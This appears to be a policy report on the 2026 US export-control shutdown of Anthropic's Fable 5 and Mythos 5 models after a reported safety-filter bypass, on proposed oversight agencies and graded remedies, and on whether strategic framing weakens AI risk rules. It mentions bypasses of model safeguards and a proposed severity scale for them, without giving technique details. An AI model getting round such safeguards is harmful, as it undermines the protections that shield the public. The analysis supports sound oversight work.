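Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters don't necessarily follow the same process (S&P Global, 2026). Three other departments may therefore examine a company's sale of chips to a foreign data centre, while Commerce alone could cut off a product that Anthropic says it had offered to hundreds of millions of people.

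Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, but said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job. That is sensible, because licensing officers are not AI testers. But he did not say what CAISI had found before 12 June, or whether it had tested Amazon's claim.

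There is a good argument for skipping a long review in an emergency, but Kessler's defence covers only part of the letter's legal basis. Lutnick also relied on the emerging-technologies power, and Congress had told several departments to help choose those technologies and to seek public comment.

Four House members, two from each party, had raised this with Lutnick on 18 June in a letter of twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, when officials had first warned Anthropic, and what would have to change before the department lifted the requirement. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored access.

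The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada. It sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the order went beyond every law that might support it. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise policies of great importance. The Supreme Court had used that doctrine in February to strike down the President's emergency tariffs.

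Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the judge never ruled. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complaining that an agency had acted "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Evidence may have existed, but neither Legion nor the public had seen it.

Anthropic had the most to gain from a court ruling but negotiated instead. It had recently filed for a stock market listing and needed its models back quickly. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also find cooperation faster than litigation. That may be good advice for each company, but if they all follow it, no court will rule on the limits of the power.

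### The letter as a safety rule

Unlike California's SB 53, Lutnick's letter could stop access at once and carried penalties large enough to worry any company. It also named who had to act, but it mostly lacked the other parts of a good safety rule.

| | What a safety rule needs | What the June letter provided |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A description of what could go wrong | A risk of diversion to military intelligence, with no particular use or user |
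| Standard | A test for when a model is too dangerous | None |
| Evidence | A finding that the company can examine and answer | No technical findings; Anthropic says that officials described their evidence only orally |
| Proportion | A remedy that fits the danger | A licence requirement for both models and nearly all foreigners |
| Appeal | Somebody independent to hear objections | A procedure for applying to the same department for a licence |
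| End date | A date or condition that ends the restriction | "Until further notice" |

The most serious defect is that the remedy does not match the harm. An American criminal who breaks into a hospital's computers does as much damage as a foreign one. Yet Anthropic could have obeyed the letter by cutting off a Canadian engineer repairing the hospital's software while continuing to serve the American criminal. The order protected the public from both American and foreign criminals only because the company couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

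Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and used nationality to block the model for everybody. That may be right, but the same approach may not work again. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the ban to let it collect information about users' citizenship. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, the same letter would leave a dangerous model available to every American.

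The missing standard matters almost as much, because if any successful bypass is enough to restrict a model, hardly any could stay on the market. The UK's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarised by MeriTalk (2026). Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls perfect safeguards currently unattainable and recommends combining filters with monitoring, checks on users and government oversight. Officials probably had a less demanding standard in mind, since they left other models alone. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that some of those models had similar hacking abilities, and no developer could tell from the letter what the standard was.

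The treatment of Mythos 5 is also hard to explain. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the filters on Fable 5, while Anthropic had already chosen Mythos 5's users individually and given them a model with fewer filters. Cutting those users off did little about the bypass and interrupted people whose job was to find flaws before attackers did. Lutnick then restored Mythos 5, the more powerful model, first, to a list of approved users, much as Anthropic had originally released it. If he had begun with that list and dealt with Fable 5 separately, he would have addressed the same worry with less disruption.

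### What the controls achieved

The order worked quickly. Anthropic switched the models off within hours, and 18 days later its product was back, with a new filter and a set of commitments. California could not have matched that under SB 53.

Lutnick gave three conditions for lifting the controls, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to:

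- look actively for security risks and deal with them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

The new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, by Anthropic's count, and passes the request to an older model. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests than before. If Anthropic was right about the danger, users got a slightly worse product in return for closing a gap that hardly mattered, but if Sacks was right, the government forced the company to fix a serious weakness it had refused to fix.

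Some of the commitments were only partly new. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had shown them Fable 5 before its release. It now promises them earlier access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work with them, and computing power for their research. The duty to report malicious activity could be valuable, since a company that hosts a model can see attacks that officials cannot.

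The most useful result may be a proposal for the standard that Lutnick's letter lacked. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. A bypass that reveals only what a free model already reveals would score low on the first criterion. The scale would give officials and companies a shared way to describe severity, though companies shouldn't be the only ones to score their own products.

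The order also influenced companies that never received a letter. On 26 June OpenAI released its next models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't. He is probably right that this deters companies, but a company that wants to avoid a letter still has to guess what would provoke one.

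The Congressional Research Service report found that the shutdown had renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American models. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European AI. It is too early to say how many foreign customers will leave, and cheaper Chinese models were attracting them anyway. Another emergency order would have little effect on customers who move to open-weight models.

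### An agency with more than one remedy

Several critics of the order still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for such a power two days before the letter arrived, in an essay that also asked for mandatory outside testing and protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to set standards and a process. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change within export law. BIS could publish the technical abilities that worry it as a temporary entry on the control list, in the same holding category it used for satellite image software in 2020. Every developer would then know the threshold, but the rule would still depend on foreign access.

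Martijn Rasser, a vice-president at the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, has the most developed plan. He wants Congress to create an independent agency, built on CAISI, that would examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat came to light later, the agency could carry out a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. It would have 30 days to get independent confirmation and publish a written decision. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

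The agency would also have remedies short of a shutdown:

| What the review finds | What the agency could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow bypass | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who misuse the model | Conditions on release, narrower access, more detailed logs |
| A dangerous ability behind safeguards that people can get round | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory repairs |
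| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other departments |

If Anthropic's account is right, the June bypass belongs in the top row, and Fable 5 would have stayed online while engineers wrote the new filter. If Sacks's account is right, it belongs in the third or fourth row. The agency would have had to choose between the two accounts and explain its choice, which nobody did in June.

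The advantage of Rasser's proposal would lie more in its choice of remedies and written reasons than in speed. Under its deadlines, a temporary order starting on 12 June could have lasted into mid-July, while Lutnick lifted his after 18 days. A review before release would not have prevented the dispute either, because government testers had already seen Fable 5 and Amazon's researchers found the bypass afterwards. Any system of this kind needs a good way to handle discoveries made after release.

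Money is an obstacle. CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, by Rasser's figures. He cites an estimate that equipping it properly would cost $84 million a year, about three times what the White House requested for fiscal 2027. An agency with a 30-day deadline and too few testers might approve models it hadn't properly examined, or hold up models for no good reason.

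Critics also fear that companies would capture the agency or politicians would steer it. The Commerce Secretary can currently dismiss CAISI's head at will, so the department's testers and the official who signs the restrictions are in the same chain of command. Rasser agrees this is a problem and proposes fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, public findings, several competing outside evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. He adds that the June order was itself a case of capture because it began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary.

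That argument is partly fair. Amazon had commercial reasons to harm Anthropic, but as an investor in the company, it had stronger reasons to protect it. Companies should also be able to report a dangerous flaw in someone else's model. The problem was that no independent tester publicly confirmed the report before the government acted on it.

### The case for a fast emergency power

An agency like Rasser's would take years to set up, and Congress may never create it. Until then, export law may be the quickest way for officials to stop a model that is helping somebody attack a power grid. An emergency stop also suits a hosted model because the company can switch it back on. Customers lose work and money if officials wrongly shut a model down for a weekend, but attackers may get into systems that take months to repair if officials wrongly leave it running.

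Rasser's timetable has a gap because the temporary order comes after the 72-hour review. In an emergency, three days is a long time to leave a dangerous model online. Officials would want to stop access first and investigate while the model was offline.

The June order is also the best argument for changing the power. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate blacklisting, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the new controls. Without a written finding, outsiders could not tell whether officials were responding to a danger or punishing a company they disliked. A power that looks political is also less useful for safety, since researchers may hesitate to report a flaw if doing so could cut off every user of the product.

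It would be better to keep the fast stop but limit how long it lasts. Congress could let officials suspend a hosted model for all users, whatever their nationality, for 72 hours. The suspension would then end unless an independent tester had confirmed the danger in writing, in which case the agency could choose among Rasser's graded remedies. For Fable 5, the 72 hours would have run out on the evening of Monday 15 June, the day Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department. To meet that deadline, government testers would have had to start on Friday night, with Amazon's report and access to the model already available to them.

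## Does treating AI as a strategic asset weaken rules about its risks?

In June 2026 officials used export law to stop an AI model because no American safety law clearly gave them that power. One possible reason for the missing law is that a government that sees AI as a source of national power hesitates to restrain the companies that build it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes the fullest case for this explanation. Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals the "Regulation Sacrifice".

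To test the claim, one first has to say what "weaken" means. Here a rule is weaker if it is missing, narrower, later or less well enforced than it would have been had the government not treated AI as a strategic asset. Nobody can observe that alternative, but strategic treatment could plausibly weaken rules in four ways, and each would leave evidence:

- **Attention:** legislators have little time for AI and spend it on beating rivals.
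- **Mission:** the government tells the agency that tests AI to promote it as well.
- **Override:** officials cite national competition as a reason to cancel or block other rules.
- **Bargaining:** a company that the country depends on gets rules softened or dropped.

The opposing claim is that security worries lead to oversight. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) recalls that when he told someone from the national security world he had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade, the person laughed and answered, "No one cared about AI until Mythos."

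The two claims predict different things:

| | If strategic treatment weakens rules | If it brings oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Talk of a race pushes out talk of risk, and people who hear it want fewer rules. | Security worries lead legislators to risks they had ignored. |
| Mission | Testing offices lose money, staff or independence. | Testing offices gain money and access to models. |
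| Override | Officials block safety rules in the name of competition. | New safety rules follow security alarms. |
| Bargaining | The most strategic companies get the lightest treatment. | The most strategic companies get the closest supervision. |

Treating AI as a strategic asset could strengthen rules about some risks and weaken rules about others. A government worried about China might test models carefully for hacking ability but ignore whether they treat job applicants fairly.

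### Whether talk of a race pushes out talk of risk

American politicians have described AI as a race for a decade. Senator Ted Cruz did so at a hearing in 2016, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026). John Moolenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, opened a June 2025 hearing by calling AI "the space race of the 21st century" (House select committee, 2025).

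Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how talk of AI as a strategic asset enters debates about oversight. Leach analysed the themes in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies serve the nation by building it. Senators took up these ideas, the last of which Leach calls "AI nationalism". In the clearest example, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to balance concerns about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead".

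Witnesses at the hearings did use national rivalry as an argument for light rules. But Leach did not count how often each idea came up or follow what the senators did afterwards, so the study can't show that the argument worked. Some of the examples fit that description only loosely. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, which is close to what Wang and colleagues recommend for reasons unrelated to China. When Senator Richard Blumenthal rejected a pause in AI development, he said it wasn't going to happen and compared the industry to a gold rush. He was arguing that development is inevitable, which a senator could also say about a purely domestic industry.

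Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue more generally that stories about AI's future narrow the policies people are willing to consider. They compared three manifestos, one by people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, one by an investor who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and one by critics of its present harms. In their reading, even the groups that worry most about harm end up with few options, such as central control. The paper uses only one text for each group and no data on policy, so it offers a hypothesis about how these stories direct attention more than a test of that hypothesis.

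State governments offer a useful comparison because they have no armies and run no export controls. Migineishvili and colleagues read the reports of 18 state AI committees and scored how fully each one covered AI's benefits and risks in nine areas. In government services, the committees earned 83 per cent of the possible score for benefits and 58 per cent for risks. They mentioned no risks in agriculture. Eleven committees cited economic growth as a motive, though fifteen cited responsible governance.

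So jobs and better public services can be enough to make a government focus on AI's benefits, even if it thinks little about foreign rivals. The states' omissions also support the opposing claim. Only 13 per cent of their reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 per cent of the research documents that Migineishvili and colleagues used as a benchmark. No committee discussed AI systems pursuing their own goals, which 48 per cent of the research documents covered. Security officials care most about cyberattacks and weapons, so leaving AI to legislators with no security role might mean these risks get less attention.

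Some members of Congress have dealt with rivalry and risk together. In a House hearing transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, the chair put models that can discover software flaws on the same agenda as the spread of Chinese models into American companies. In April 2026 another House subcommittee met to discuss AI's potential, but its members ended up discussing their fears, according to an article that Rep. Min's office republished. One member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another about fake pornographic images of real people. A third, John McGuire, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action for "moral" reasons. He saw an AI system's moral restraint as a danger, which suggests how a military view of AI can change what counts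 as a risk.

### What people want after hearing about China

The best test would be to randomly assign people to read a message about either racing China or safety, then ask whether they support a particular rule. No published experiment seems to do exactly this, but three are similar.

The earliest is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey of the American public. Everybody read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles:

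- a call to invest heavily and stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official
- a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- the same warning, with Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for the good of all people

The researchers asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers of AI, for instance by agreeing on common safety standards. The call to stay ahead of China changed the answers very little. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, cutting agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. Support for more military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation on safety, with a correlation of −0.05.

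This is mild evidence against the idea that talk of an AI race lowers support for safety measures. But the comparison group had also read that a race was under way, so the experiment could only measure the effect of the extra article. The experiment also took place years before most people had used a chatbot.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators in late 2021. Each legislator received one of six messages, assigned at random. Some messages told a story about either competition with China or Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave facts, and a comparison group received only basic information about the think tank. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on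 a link or signed up for an online seminar.

The stories raised legislators' engagement by 30 per cent over the basic message. Messages about economics and geopolitics did no better than messages about ethics and social harm, whichever party the legislator belonged to. China does not seem to have interested them more than other subjects. But a legislator who clicks on a link may not vote for a bill, and because each legislator got only one message, the experiment can't show whether one subject displaces another.

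The result that best fits the weakening claim comes from China. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded a random group of Chinese internet users about the rivalry with the United States over AI or about American sanctions on Chinese companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their personal data, and so to give up some of their own protection. This doesn't show whether they would also have wanted a weaker privacy law, and Americans might not react the same way.

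Opinion polls can't establish causes, but several have asked Americans to choose between safety rules and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The survey was co-sponsored by the Special Competitive Studies Project, Martijn Rasser's think tank, which works on competition with China and had no obvious reason to favour that result. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

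For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults the strongest arguments on each side before asking their views. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79 per cent wanted AI programs that make life-changing decisions, such as who gets a loan, to pass a government test before use, compared with 81 per cent in 2024.

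The same researchers asked about a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Opponents' argument was directly about rivalry, as they said that American restraint could give enemies an advantage. Support was still 74 per cent, down from 81 per cent the year before, the largest change among the proposals with published figures for both years. A single fall of seven points, in a survey with a margin of error of three, is only weak evidence that rivalry matters more when the subject is military.

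Support for oversight also depends on how the question is worded. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. This is weak evidence because the questions differed in more than their framing, but it does not suggest that security language makes oversight more popular.

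RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of respondents rated US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 for importance, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. Americans seem to want both leadership and safety rules. If treating AI as a strategic asset weakens those rules, it probably does so by influencing officials and companies, without changing many voters' minds.

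### One agency with two jobs

Officials have said fairly openly that they want fewer rules for strategic reasons. In its August 2026 strategy, the White House says that "excessive regulation" must be removed if it inhibits industry's contribution to national security. It wants to shape international norms, standards and governance for the listed technologies to "enable rather than hinder U.S. competitiveness". It also tells agencies to use national-security exemptions from existing rules more fully, including in testing and evaluation, and not to let advisory boards impose requirements on research programmes.

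This is close to the belief that Abiri criticises, but the White House also writes that agencies should cut unnecessary burdens "while protecting safety and security", and it never defines "excessive". The passage on standards may have more practical effect. Regulators often rely on technical standards to decide what counts as an adequate test. If American delegates judge a draft standard by whether it helps American companies, they may oppose a useful test because it is expensive.

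CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, went through a similar change in 2025. Until that June it was the US AI Safety Institute, set up by the Biden administration in 2023. Under its new name it kept the job of testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the department also told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. An office with both jobs has a reason to play down a flaw in an American model, since foreign regulators could use the finding.

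The prediction about agencies is least accurate on funding. The White House's fiscal 2027 request for CAISI nearly equals the office's total funding since 2024. The administration changed the office's name and purpose and then asked Congress to expand it.

The June dispute over Anthropic's models also does not fit the prediction that the tester would go easy on companies. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers considered the original safeguards very strong, and the Commerce Secretary restricted the models anyway. If that account is right, the testers had too little influence over the department.

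CAISI's new purpose has narrowed its focus to capabilities that threaten national security, so a model that gives bad medical advice or discriminates in hiring is mostly outside its work.

### Competition as a reason to block state laws

The strongest evidence that treating AI as a strategic asset weakens rules about its risks comes from federal efforts to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Abiri notes that supporters warned of losing an AI arms race to China without the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

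States kept passing AI laws. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a count of one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. California passed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote, and New York and Illinois followed. Voters seem to side with the states. Overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal in the survey for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), with only 16 per cent support.

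Federal officials have tried to use competition as grounds for overriding AI rules, and so far they have mostly failed. The attempts may still have had some effect, because a legislator who expects a lawsuit from the Justice Department may write a narrower bill or none. Nobody can count how many bills went unwritten for this reason.

Apart from concerns about China, supporters of federal override also argue that a company following fifty sets of rules will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing. Whether override weakens safety therefore depends on what replaces the state laws, and the 2025 ban would not have replaced them.

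Congress is now discussing replacements. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

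Congress does not seem to have passed a general law on the safety of advanced models, but it has legislated on AI as a strategic asset. The White House's August strategy describes a 2025 law that made permanent its programme restricting American investment in rivals' technology, and lists AI among the sectors covered. In January 2026 the House also passed the bill on remote access to controlled technology. The attention route predicts this pattern, but the same pattern could have arisen without any talk of a race, because a bill against Chinese companies has few American opponents, while a safety bill imposes costs on some of the country's richest companies.

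### Companies that the country needs

AI companies cite their strategic value when they lobby. In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri recounts. Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of the global competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the spread of such arguments through Washington.

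The lobbying probably did not decide much, because President Trump had already signed an order in January 2025 that treated existing AI safeguards as a threat to American leadership. When the companies wrote in March, the administration already favoured what they were asking for.

Anthropic's strategic value did not stop the Pentagon from designating it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. The company had wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next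 Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm HSF Kramer wrote in November that the ruling still stood.

The Pentagon has a serious argument, which the appeals court accepted. A company that can change a model after delivery might alter it during a military operation. Elected governments usually decide how to use lawful weapons, and a general would not want a supplier's employees to be able to veto a mission.

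The case still shows strategic treatment working against a safeguard, though not through bargaining by the company. A developer set two limits on the use of its product, and the government punished it for insisting on them. The limits were contract terms, so no public rule became weaker. But few laws restrict military AI, so a supplier's conditions may be among the few limits for now. Other companies that sell to the Pentagon have now seen that a supplier can be punished for insisting on such conditions.

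Some companies have used their importance to ask for more regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks may be right about the details, because the largest companies can most easily afford to comply. But the plan would also restrain Amodei's own company, Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that strategic companies always bargain for less oversight.

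### What the security alarm brought

Rinehart dates the change in federal policy to Anthropic's unveiling of Mythos in early April 2026. Before that, the administration strongly favoured innovation, and companies could train, test and release models freely. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a classified process for measuring models' abilities on set tests, in which companies take part voluntarily. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

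The next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported the first firm dates:

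| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls |

This supports the rival claim fairly well, since the most strategic companies are getting the closest supervision. The administration spent 2025 removing AI rules, but it now has promises from six leading companies to undergo outside audits, which SB 53 does not require.

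The audits may be weak. The companies hire the auditors, who are due to start a month before the minimum standards exist and so may have little to audit against at first. The commitments are voluntary, and a future president could lose interest in them. A company that broke its commitments would face no set penalty, though it might well worry about receiving a letter like the one in June.

Rinehart, who had worked on AI policy for years before security officials took it up, regards the change as a loss. He describes an "ad hoc licensing regime" in which a company's freedom to release a model depends on standards that officials write in secret and enforce at their discretion. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* objects to securitizing AI, which means treating it as a threat that justifies exceptional measures, and recommends managing its risks through ordinary policymaking. Oversight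 adopted out of alarm can start quickly, but Congress has not approved its terms and outsiders can't easily check it. The secrecy is partly justified, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help hackers, but it also means that a hospital choosing an AI model may never learn how the model scored.

Security oversight is also selective. The June testing excluded open-weight models, and neither the testing nor the export controls covered harms such as discrimination or job losses. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Roll Call, 70 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities. The federal government has taken no comparable action in response to that concern.

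### The race, or a dislike of regulation?

The hardest problem with all this evidence is that a government that dislikes regulation may both describe AI development as a race and choose weak rules. The race language would then accompany the weak rules without causing them.

Two policy changes help separate the causes. Throughout the period described below, American leaders treated AI as strategic and the White House list included it.

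| | Biden administration, from 2023 | Trump administration, to March 2026 | Trump administration, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic treatment | Chip controls, to stop China reaching the most advanced AI first | "Global dominance" in AI as the goal | The same goal, and a new strategy and list |
| Oversight of risks | An executive order telling agencies to oversee AI; the AI Safety Institute | Repeal of that order; CAISI; moves against state laws | Model testing; the June export controls; the Accord |

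Transformer describes how Biden officials came to believe that advanced AI might arrive suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. They believed in the race to build it as firmly as their successors did, but still set up the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration continued the race but removed much of the oversight, most likely because of its view of regulation. In the spring of 2026, with its ambitions and general dislike of rules unchanged, it added oversight after a model showed alarming hacking skills.

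Three periods are a very small sample, and much else changed between them, especially the abilities of the models. The comparison also can't rule out that strategic treatment weakened the rules by a similar amount in each period. Without the race, the Biden administration might have pushed for a binding safety law, and the Trump administration might have repealed less. But if strategic treatment alone decided how strict the rules were, they should have changed much less than they did.

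Abiri's own analysis helps to explain the difference. A government that wants to lead in AI has reason to drop safety rules only if it also believes three other things:

- the lead gained by moving faster will last
- rules slow companies down a great deal
- moving faster makes the country safer overall

Abiri disputes all three. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, which suggests that leads are short-lived. Studies of environmental regulation mostly find small effects on competitiveness, though AI may differ. A general dislike of regulation shows up in the belief that rules are very costly. Two governments that value AI equally can write quite different laws because they disagree about that cost.

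Republican voters care more than Democrats about leading in AI, but they are not consistently less supportive of rules. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. In the University of Maryland survey a year earlier, 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats wanted government tests for AI that makes important decisions. Change Research found Republicans slightly more opposed to regulation than Democrats, although more Republicans supported it than opposed it.

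That could change if AI becomes an ordinary partisan issue, because a legislator's party may then predict their votes on AI safety better than their views on China do. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines this process through a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states and a study of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

A fairly cheap experiment could help answer this question. Schiff and Schiff have already shown that researchers can email every state legislator in the country. A new study could send them all the same summary of a bill modelled on SB 53 and ask whether they would vote for it. One randomly chosen group would first read a paragraph about competing with China, and another would first read one about AI-assisted cyberattacks.

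## How do other governments combine lists and risk rules?

China, the European Union, South Korea and the United Kingdom all list AI in some form, and all but the United Kingdom have binding rules written for it. This is rough evidence that treating AI as a strategic asset does not crowd out rules about its risks.

| | List that names AI | What the list triggers | Risk rules | Position in late 2026 |
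|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Export catalogue | A ban or a licence requirement for sending technology abroad | Separate rules for recommendation algorithms, fake media, generative AI and other uses | A draft would add 23 AI technologies. The risk rules are in force, but there is no single AI law. |
| European Union | Critical technology areas (2023) | Risk assessments and reviews of investment | AI Act | Duties for the most capable models apply. Most duties for high-risk uses have been put back. |
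| South Korea | National strategic technologies | Priority for research money | AI Basic Act | In force since January, with fines on hold at first |
| United Kingdom | Sensitive sectors in an investment law | Government approval before somebody buys a large stake in a company | None specific to AI | The government wants international principles first. |

### China's export catalogue

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly maintain a catalogue, dating from 2001, of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Companies cannot export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). The catalogue covers know-how more than goods, so a factory can usually export goods made with a listed method but can't freely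 export the method.

CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, includes silkworm breeding, calligraphy paper and satellite encryption. Chinese officials can list a technology on grounds of national security, public morality, human health or the environment. One prohibited entry covers editing the genes of human embryos, eggs and sperm in ways that are ethically controversial and could do great harm. American officials would struggle to justify that entry under Ding and Dafoe's test of what is strategic, because the harm has little to do with rivals.

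The AI entries in the July 2025 edition are narrow. They include speech recognition for Chinese and minority languages, software for grading exams, and translation from Chinese that scores above 4.5 out of 5. Another entry covers algorithms that learn users' tastes to recommend content. Officials added it in 2020, when the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. The entry meant that a sale including the algorithm would need Beijing's permission.

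### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. These are some of the AI entries:

| Export ban | Export licence |
|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it | AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities |
| Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data | Models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities |
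| AI agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Designs for some advanced AI chips and memory chips; voiceprint recognition |

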